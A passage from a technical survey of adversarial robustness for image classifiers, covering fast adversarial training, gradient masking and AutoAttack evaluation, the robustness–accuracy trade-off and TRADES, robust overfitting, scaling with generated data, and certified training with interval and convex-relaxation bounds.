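Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that training only on the corners of the perturbation set, where every pixel has moved by exactly ε, is enough. They forced every perturbation in ten-step PGD training onto a corner and got a robust accuracy of 50.6%, against 50.5% for the usual version. Wong and colleagues had thought the random start helped because training then covered the whole set instead of only its corners. The two-ReLU example fits their explanation. With a random start and a step of 1.25, a quarter of the attacks land where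 the margin is negative, but a step of 2 always ends at −1 or 1 and misses that region. However, that example has a single input, and an image has vastly more corners.

They argued that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did about as well as the random start (45.4% against 45.6%, with each run stopped before it collapsed). The random start also stops working at larger ε. It gave 0% again at ε = 10/255, and free training collapsed too at 16/255.

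Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore penalised the non-linearity directly. GradAlign adds this term to the FGSM training loss, where λ sets its weight and η is a random shift within the ε-ball:

λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))).

Training with the gradient penalty prevented the collapse even at ε = 32/255. At 16/255 it reached 28.9% accuracy under PGD, compared with 33.2% for ten-step PGD training. It took about three times as long as plain FGSM training, because minimizing a penalty that contains gradients requires differentiating twice.

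De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, obtained the same benefit from noise alone. Their method, N-FGSM, shifts every pixel by a random amount of up to 2ε, takes a full FGSM step from there and does not clip the result back into the ε-ball. If ε is 8 brightness levels, a pixel can end up 24 levels from its clean value. Clipping had contributed to the collapse, because it removed much of the FGSM step and left a perturbation closer to random noise. N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign with a third of the compute. Its perturbations are longer than those of random-start FGSM, which is evidence against the idea that keeping perturbations short prevents the collapse. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss surface stayed smooth, as it does with GradAlign, but it is still unclear why strong noise has this effect.

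The best fast method so far is Pan's. Its loss penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. After every epoch, the method measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images, and if that accuracy is more than eight points below its earlier best, it replaces the weights with their running average. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without this reset and none of four collapsed with it. Pan notes that, with so few runs, the true collapse rate with the reset could still be as high as 53%.

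*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods using the same ResNet-18 and training schedule. The table gives some of its CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, along with Pan's later result under the same protocol. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 33 min |
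| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 32 min |
| Free training | 44.3% | 33 min |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 min |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 63 min |
| PGD | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 117 min |

FGSM scores well above zero here because the benchmark keeps the weights from the epoch with the best held-out PGD accuracy, which comes before any collapse. The fast methods all used weight averaging, so the last row is the fair comparison. Pan's method matches its accuracy in about half the time. Instability remains a risk. Over three runs, the accuracy of random-start FGSM had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared with 0.15 for PGD with weight averaging.

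### Gradient masking

A collapsed network is an example of gradient masking, in which a network looks robust because its gradients point the attack in the wrong directions, although adversarial examples still exist. Multi-step attacks can fail for this reason too. After the collapse, Pan measured 86% accuracy under three-step PGD on a network that ten-step PGD broke. One of Pan's runs kept a high score under ten-step PGD on the held-out images after it had lost its robustness on the test set.

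Training can produce masking by accident, but many published defences had it built in. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven depended on masking. Some used a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixels to a few levels. Others changed the input or the network at random, so the gradient changed each time, or ran such a long computation that gradients became too small or too large to use. Each of these methods has a countermeasure. For example, an attacker can replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or average the gradient over many random draws. Such attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. PGD training was among the few defences they did not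 defeat.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry tested thirteen defences published at major conferences, most of which had already been evaluated against adaptive attacks, and circumvented them all. No single attack worked on every defence. The original evaluations had often used attacks that were too complicated or did not target the part of the defence that mattered.

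### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Custom attacks require experts' time, and their results are hard to compare. In 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning, as a minimum standard. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

The first attack is a version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy and adjusts its step size automatically, halving it when progress stalls and resuming from the best point so far. But the gradient of cross-entropy can become zero. If the correct class's score is 200 higher than the others, each other class has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, making the gradient zero too. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its answers. The second attack therefore uses the same search with a different loss, the gap between the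 correct class's score and a chosen wrong class's score, divided by a gap among the network's highest scores so that any constant factor cancels out. It tries up to nine wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer and checks whether it lies inside the ε-ball. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masked gradients cannot stop it. It recolours randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error.

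Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended models. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), they measured lower robust accuracy than the published figure in all but one case, often by more than ten points. A PGD-trained network lost much less in Pan and Yao's benchmark, falling from 46.3% under 50-step PGD to 44.3% under AutoAttack. A network trained with SSAT, a single-step method, scored higher under PGD, at 51.5%, but fell to 38.3% under AutoAttack.

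RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, with a fixed perturbation set for each leaderboard. To limit masking, it excludes networks that have random components, gradients that are mostly zero, or an internal optimisation loop. If someone finds a stronger adaptive attack on an entry, the leaderboard can record the lower robust accuracy. Pan and Yao point out that the entries differ in network design, training time and extra data, so a higher rank does not imply a better training method. AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, and Talluri cites a later attack that beat it on 16 of 20 defended models.

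### Why PGD training survived

PGD training produces an ordinary deterministic classifier with no added component that blocks gradients, so an attacker can differentiate it as easily as the trainer did. The training attack also takes several steps from a new random point each time, so a bump in the loss that defeats one long step usually won't defeat the whole attack. The number of steps needed depends on ε, though. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests at ε = 16/255, two-step PGD training averaged only 9.9% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 14 points, because some runs collapsed.

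Exact verification gives direct evidence that the measured robustness of small networks is real. Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks that an exact solver could verify at ε = 0.1. The PGD-trained network's robust accuracy was 97.7% when measured with PGD and 96.7% when computed exactly. For the network trained with random-start FGSM, it was 97.5% and 96.8%. The solver was too slow for ε = 0.3 or for colour images, where the evidence for robustness is years of failed attempts to break PGD-trained networks.

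Variants of PGD training don't always share this record. TRADES, a popular variant, adds the ordinary loss on clean images to a penalty on how much an attack can change the network's output. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that some runs end with masked gradients and an inflated PGD score. Talluri lists batch size, learning rate and the weight of the penalty as the settings that affect this. The penalty resembles logit pairing, an earlier technique that researchers abandoned because it had the same fault. Talluri also describes a way to check whether the attack has converged, and a remedy, adding Gaussian noise to the training images.

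## The price in accuracy, and what data and scale have bought

PGD training makes networks more robust but less accurate on clean images, as Mądry and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable. Some argue that robust networks must give up features that help on clean images. Others argue that the networks only lack enough training data. Later work tested this second explanation with hundreds of millions of generated images.

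### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is random, with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

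A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all of them predicts it well. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99.8% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by ε = 2η = 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03y, which makes a classifier that relies on the average almost always wrong. The same shift is far too small to change the sign of x₁, which is either +1 or −1.

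Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ on this problem. For example, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on 1% of inputs. Since x₁ is misleading on 5% of inputs, the classifier must get at least four-fifths of those right by predicting the opposite of x₁. An attacker can take an input with a correct x₁ and shift its weak features until it looks just like an input with a misleading x₁ and the opposite label. The classifier still predicts the opposite of x₁ at least four-fifths of the time, which is now wrong, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

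A classifier that uses x₁ alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a standard type of linear classifier, adversarial training produces this classifier, while ordinary training produces one with more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. More data would not remove the conflict between clean and robust accuracy, because it comes from the distribution. In their experiments on real images, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but lowered it on the full data sets.

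### Robust learning needs more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a problem in which an accurate and robust classifier exists but takes far more data to learn than one that is only accurate. The two classes are clouds of points in d dimensions, centred on θ and −θ. The coordinates of θ have a typical size of 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of about d^¼. Multiplying just one example by its label gives the weights of a linear classifier with at most 1% error.

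One example is too few to train a robust linear classifier because an attacker can reduce the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With one example, the weights are mostly noise of size d^¼, so this penalty is about ε · d · d^¼. The clean margin is only about d, because the noise largely cancels in the margin but not in the sum of absolute values. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, which brings the penalty below the margin once n exceeds roughly ε²√d.

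Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With ε fixed, the amount of data needed grows as √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, where d is 3,072. This figure is only a rough guide because it leaves out the constants and real images are not distributed so simply.

They also studied a problem with only two possible values per pixel, where one example is again enough if the classifier thresholds its input. This fits the thresholds that PGD training found on MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they suggest that the data set may be too small, which would explain why robustness on its training images carries over poorly to new ones.

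### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Tsipras and colleagues' argument holds only if classes overlap or nearly touch. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the gaps between image classes. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in at least one pixel value, nearly seven times the usual ε of 0.031. Three other data sets also had gaps wider than 2ε after the researchers removed a few duplicated or very noisy images.

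If classes are more than 2r apart, a classifier can be perfect on both clean inputs and inputs that an attacker has moved by up to r. One such classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. This works because an attacked input is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other.

This proves that a robust classifier exists, but constructing it requires knowing every image that belongs to each class, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training examples, so the result is compatible with that of Schmidt and colleagues. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods. They found that these methods left large gaps between training and test accuracy, and that dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gaps for two of them. Tsipras and colleagues had also allowed for perfect classifiers, but pointed out that existing networks may still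 rely on fragile features for their accuracy, in which case robust training will reduce it.

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) attribute the conflict between robustness and accuracy to the training objective. The usual definition of robustness requires the same output across the whole ε-ball, which can smooth the network too much. Their alternative lets the output vary where the true class probabilities vary. They acknowledge that a trade-off remains in practice when data are limited.

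### The TRADES loss

Practitioners still have to decide how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned that decision into a single number in the TRADES loss. An attacker succeeds on an input if the network is already wrong there, or if it is right but gives another answer somewhere in the ε-ball. The two cases cannot coincide, so

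robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Both terms count mistakes, and gradient descent cannot minimise a count. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace each count with a smooth loss. Take two classes, and let the sign of f(x) be the network's answer. The product f(x)·y is negative when the clean answer is wrong, and f(x)·f(x + δ) is negative when the perturbation changes the answer. A decreasing function φ that is at least 1 at zero gives an upper bound on each count, and the sum to minimise is

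φ(f(x)·y) + max over δ in S of φ(f(x)·f(x + δ)/λ),

where λ is a positive constant. With more than two classes, cross-entropy takes the place of the first term and a measure of the difference between two outputs takes the place of the second:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(p(x), p(x + δ)).

p(x) is the list of class probabilities for x, and β corresponds to 1/λ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over the classes, which is zero when the lists p and q are identical. PGD approximates the maximum. It must start slightly away from the clean image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero there.

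Two hypothetical networks for a two-class problem illustrate the effect of β. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under attack, while network B gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Their clean losses are 0.11 and 0.36, and their divergences are 0.23 and 0.02. With β = 1, A has the lower total loss, 0.33 against 0.38. With β = 6, B has the lower total, 0.49 against 1.46, although it is no better under attack and less confident on the clean image. A very large β favours a network that gives every image the same output.

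Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, under 20-step PGD with ε = 0.031:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points, but raising it from 2 to 5 lowers clean accuracy more than it raises robust accuracy. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

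The divergence term does not involve the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) extends TRADES in this way, using an ordinarily trained classifier's predictions as targets for the unlabelled images.

### Robust overfitting

With a wide network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.0% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that most of this advantage came from stopping training early. The best weights they saved while training a network with PGD reached 57.7% under the same attack. When they let TRADES run to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

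Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. Soon after the first cut in the learning rate, robust accuracy on test images peaks. It then declines, while the loss on attacked training images continues to fall. Ordinary training seldom has this problem, and practitioners usually train for as long as they can afford. The decline is gradual, and the network still resists multi-step attacks on its training images, which a network that has undergone catastrophic overfitting does not. The table gives their results for ℓ∞ attacks, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers:

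| Data set | ε | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy for this overfitting is early stopping. Choosing the best weights by their test accuracy would inflate the result, so Rice and colleagues chose them by accuracy on 1,000 held-out training images. A ResNet-18 chosen this way reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, against 53.3% for the best weights in hindsight. Penalties on large weights, blanking out patches of the images, and blending pairs of images all gave lower robust accuracy at the end of training than early stopping did. Wider networks also overfitted, although their best robust accuracy was higher. Only adding 500,000 images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, clearly improved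 on early stopping, raising the best robust accuracy to 59.8%.

Weight averaging improves robust accuracy beyond what early stopping achieves. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, which already used the best epoch, averaging raised the robust accuracy of PGD training by about six points.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) proposes another remedy, which perturbs the weights as well as the images. Before each update, it shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss on the attacked images, then computes the gradient at the shifted weights. This favours solutions where small changes in the weights have little effect. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the gain mainly to reduced robust overfitting, and reports that large shifts lower even the best robust accuracy, apparently because the network uses capacity to resist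 them.

Robust overfitting still has no accepted explanation. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified network's test error stays low even when it fits the attacked training data perfectly, if the signal in the data is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbations are moderate.

### Generated images

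Generated images can supplement scarce data in robust training. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images by removing the noise in steps. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used one to generate 50 million images like those in CIFAR-10, a thousand times as many as in the original training set, and reached 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

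Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the share of generated images while keeping the network and the other training settings the same. They used the images of Wang and colleagues and measured robust accuracy with 40-step PGD:

| Generated share of training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
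| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Both accuracies rose by about 17 points. An inherent conflict cannot explain a loss of clean accuracy that disappears when the same network gets more data, so this result strongly supports Schmidt and colleagues. However, the first row exaggerates the effect, because Wu and colleagues did not use early stopping and their network was a vision transformer, which compares all patches of an image with one another and easily overfits small data sets.

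Plentiful data also changes the effect of β. In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, raising β from 2 to 6 lowered both clean accuracy, from 95.2% to 93.1%, and AutoAttack accuracy, from 71.2% to 70.7%.

### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set out to predict how far more data and larger networks could go. They trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. One of the formulas they fitted to the TRADES loss on attacked test images is

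loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data set grows. E is the loss that would remain with both infinitely large.

B and E also depend on the quality of the images, which Bartoldson and colleagues measure by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. B and E are each proportional to a power of (1 + FID), so poorer images raise the loss that remains however many are used. The formula also predicted the losses for two sets of images that the researchers had not used to fit it.

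For a given amount of computation, the formula implies a best split between N and D. With good images, both should grow at nearly the same rate, so with 100 times the computation, the network should be about 9 times as large and trained on about 11 times as many images. By this standard, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images. With the same computation, a network less than a third as large reached 71.59%. The largest network of Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with 300 million different generated images, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

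The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect images. Human performance is estimated at about the same level, and reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The largest training run in the study used a little over 10²¹ operations. The prediction is fragile because it extrapolates about nine powers of ten beyond the data, and it assumes that the training method and type of network stay the same.

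A different type of network, the vision transformer of Wu and colleagues, has already done somewhat better. It matched the earlier convolutional networks with a third of their weights. Enlarging it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 71.31% to 72.17%, while training the smaller version three times as long raised accuracy to 72.52%. The larger network, trained for five times the original length, reached 74.97%. Its accuracy on clean images was 95.76%, slightly above that of Mądry and colleagues' network after ordinary training.

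Scale improves robustness less without adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models against visible alterations, such as geometric masks and changes of style, that were not bounded by ε. Attacks succeeded about 3 percentage points less often for every tenfold increase in training data. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more images, so data quality mattered here too.

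### Attacked images that people misread

The predicted ceiling near 90% led Bartoldson and colleagues to ask whether the remaining images could be classified. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, so three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%.

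The three people also mislabelled roughly one in nine of the clean versions of the same 2,629 images, so the attack did not cause all their errors, though they were about 25 points more accurate on the clean versions. To separate hard images from those the attack had spoiled, the team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or one person gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, no longer matched their labels. In 39% of those, the attacked image looked like a clear picture of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

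The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only three judges, all from the research team. But the examples show that a shift of 8/255 can change what people see in a tiny picture, at least when the attack targets a robust network. They also weaken the argument from separated classes, because Yang and colleagues measured distances between existing photographs, and an attacker can create a convincing bird that resembles no bird in the data set.

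Even so, robust networks do not classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time on its own disputed images. The average had to be one half, because each choice matched exactly one classifier in the pair, but no classifier did much better than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to generate the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

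### The remaining gap

Papers on robust training usually compare a new network with earlier robust ones, which hides what robustness costs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks from RobustBench with that of ordinary networks. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points, first against an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, then against the best ordinary network on record:

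| Data set and attack | Robust networks | Mean robust accuracy | Shortfall, similar design | Shortfall, best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

Bunzel could not find the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network for every design, so 94 of the 184 matches use a related design. With exact matches only, the shortfall on CIFAR-100 drops to 14.0 points, and the other three shortfalls change by about half a point or less. Some robust networks also trained on millions of generated images that their ordinary counterparts did not have. Those images might have improved the ordinary networks too, so the comparison can understate how much accuracy robust training loses.

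In Bunzel's collection, whose newest entries date from 2024, the most robust networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both use MeanSparse, a method applied after training that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. The CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. The best ordinary network reaches 99.5%, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many errors on unaltered images. The ImageNet network reaches 62.12% under AutoAttack and 78.80% on clean images, where the best ordinary network reaches 91.0%. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

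## Training on a proved bound: intervals and convex relaxations

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared training on attacks with training on proved bounds in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. A small convolutional network trained on MNIST with PGD at ε = 0.3 classified 91.0% of the test digits correctly under PGD, but the best of five bounding methods could certify only 11.9%. When they trained the same network on an upper-bound loss instead, certified accuracy rose to between 69.8% and 86.8%, depending on the bounding method, and was highest with the crudest one.

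### Interval bound propagation

That method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. For a pixel with value x, the limits are x − ε and x + ε. Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. The centres and radii of its outputs are

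μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The centre is 2(0.5) − 3(0.2) + 1 = 1.4 and the radius is 2(0.1) + 3(0.1) = 0.5, so the output lies between 0.9 and 1.9. The negative weight lowers the centre, but it widens the interval just as a positive weight would.

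A ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so we only need to apply the ReLU to the two limits. An interval from −2 to 3 becomes one from 0 to 3. The same rule works for any other activation function that never decreases.

The worst-case logits, or output scores, combine the lower limit for the correct class with the upper limit for every other class. Cross-entropy falls as the correct class's score rises and grows as any other score rises, so the loss on these logits is an upper bound on the loss under any allowed perturbation. Computing the limits takes about as much computation as two forward passes. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 3.5 seconds with IBP, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and 8.5 seconds for seven-step PGD.

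IBP bounds are loose because they are computed as if all the neurons in a layer could reach their worst limits at once. This is why the proved margin of the two-ReLU network in the first section was −0.5. The same problem arises at the output, because the scores of different classes depend on the same neurons. Suppose the correct class scores 3h and another class 2h, where h is a hidden neuron between 1 and 2. IBP compares the lowest score of the correct class, 3 (at h = 1), with the highest score of the other, 4 (at h = 2), so the proof fails. The real difference is h, which is always at least 1. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the last affine layer with the comparison between classes and bound each difference directly, which helped small networks most.

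### Schedules that make IBP trainable

Intervals can widen enormously with depth because radii add up. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs and its weights average 0.03 in absolute value, its radius is about 30 times that of its inputs. Three such layers would multiply ε by 27,000, ignoring whatever the ReLUs cut off. At the start of training, the upper-bound loss is therefore a poor estimate of the real worst-case loss.

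Gowal and colleagues start with ε = 0, where the upper-bound loss equals the ordinary loss, and raise ε gradually. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, networks trained without this ramp-up reached an accuracy of 11.35% at best, which a network can get by calling every digit a one. A second schedule controls the mixture of losses:

κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (upper-bound loss).

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 or 0 while ε rises. For CIFAR-10, training took 100,000 steps. The first 5,000 used only the clean loss, and ε rose over the next 50,000. The final ε was 10% larger than the one used in testing, because training with a slightly larger ε generalized better to new images.

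Such long schedules take a lot of computation. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Shi and colleagues shortened the ramp-up in 2021 and improved the results by adding batch normalisation, a special weight initialisation and a regularisation term. Current methods still use their regularisation term.

During training, the network changes until the loose bound becomes nearly exact for it. Gowal and colleagues checked this by certifying their trained networks both with IBP alone and with a slow solver. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP certified 91.8% of test images and the solver 92.0%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the figures were 31.6% and 32.0%. The gap was large only at the smaller ε of 2/255, where IBP certified 44.1% and the solver 50.0%.

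### Convex relaxation and the dual bound

A tighter bound has to keep track of how neurons depend on their shared inputs. This is easy for affine layers and for ReLUs whose input cannot change sign, because all of these are linear. The difficulty lies with unstable ReLUs, whose input v may be anywhere between a negative limit l and a positive limit u. Wong and Kolter replace the bent graph of such a ReLU with the smallest triangle that contains it. The output z may then take any value that satisfies

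z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

The last condition describes the area under the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). In the two-ReLU network, l = −1 and u = 1, so this is the line (x + 1)/2, which raised the proved margin from −0.5 to the exact margin of 0.5.

Once every unstable ReLU is replaced by its triangle, finding the lowest possible margin is a linear program, because the quantity to minimise and the constraints are all linear. Standard solvers are too slow to use in training, since the program has a variable for every neuron and must be solved separately for each image and each wrong class. Wong and Kolter instead use the dual, a second linear program in which any permitted solution gives a lower bound on the first program's minimum. A permitted solution that is quick to compute therefore still proves a lower bound on the margin, even if it isn't optimal.

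They show that one permitted solution comes from a single backward pass through a slightly modified network. The pass starts with the margin and works out how strongly it depends on each neuron, as backpropagation does. At a stable ReLU, the coefficient passes through unchanged or becomes zero. At an unstable one, it shrinks by the factor u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper edge. If a is the resulting list of coefficients on the pixels and c collects the constants, then

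margin ≥ a·x + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|).

This is the formula for a linear classifier under attack, applied to a linear lower bound on the network's margin. In the two-ReLU network, the first unit is stable, so its coefficient in the margin stays at 1. The second is unstable, so its coefficient changes from −1 to −0.5. Both units take x as input, so a = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The two biases add 1 and 0.5 to the constant, and the upper edge's intercept subtracts 0.5, which gives c = 1. With x = 0 and ε = 1, the margin is at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

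The procedure needs the limits l and u for every hidden neuron, and Wong and Kolter compute them by applying the same bound to each layer in turn. Their convolutional MNIST network had a proved error rate below 5.8% at ε = 0.1, while a competing method from the same period, which was limited to two-layer networks, guaranteed only that the error rate was at most 35%. But computing the hidden limits makes training slow. Gowal and colleagues measured a later, faster version of the method at two minutes per epoch, about 34 times as long as IBP.

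### CROWN and CROWN-IBP

CROWN, another relaxation from 2018, keeps the upper edge of the triangle but uses only one of the two lower edges at each unstable ReLU. It uses z ≥ 0 if −l ≥ u and z ≥ v otherwise, which leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. For l = −3 and u = 1, z ≥ 0 leaves an area of 2 and z ≥ v leaves an area of 6, so CROWN uses z ≥ 0. It then substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until the bound depends only on the input.

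*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a current verifier that splits the input region into smaller boxes if the linear bound fails to prove the property. It bounds each box separately, processing tens of thousands in parallel on a graphics processor. Splitting can make even plain interval bounds tight enough to prove a property. In the two-ReLU network, IBP proves a margin of 0.5 on both halves of the range, from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1, because neither ReLU is unstable within a half. There is little time for splitting during training, however.

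In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced CROWN-IBP, which needs less computation than CROWN because it uses fast interval bounds for the hidden layers and CROWN only for the final bound. During the ramp-up, a weight β can shift the loss from the CROWN-IBP bound to the plain IBP bound. Training then starts with the tighter bound, while the network's intervals are still wide, and moves to the looser one after the network has adapted. CROWN-IBP had lower clean and certified error rates than the other IBP methods it was compared with.

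### The paradox of certified training

A method can do better by switching to a looser bound, which seems odd. Jovanović and colleagues studied this by training the same networks with five relaxations, each used alone throughout training. To measure tightness, they took an ordinarily trained MNIST network, plotted the share of images each relaxation could certify at each ε, and computed the area under the curve. The table compares tightness with certified accuracy after training, on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. DeepZ is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's relaxation. hBox uses intervals at unstable ReLUs but keeps the exact linear relation at stable ones.

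| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Sensitivity | Certified, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | low | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | low | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the shift to IBP | 2.15 | no | high | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | high | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | high | 70.2% | out of memory |

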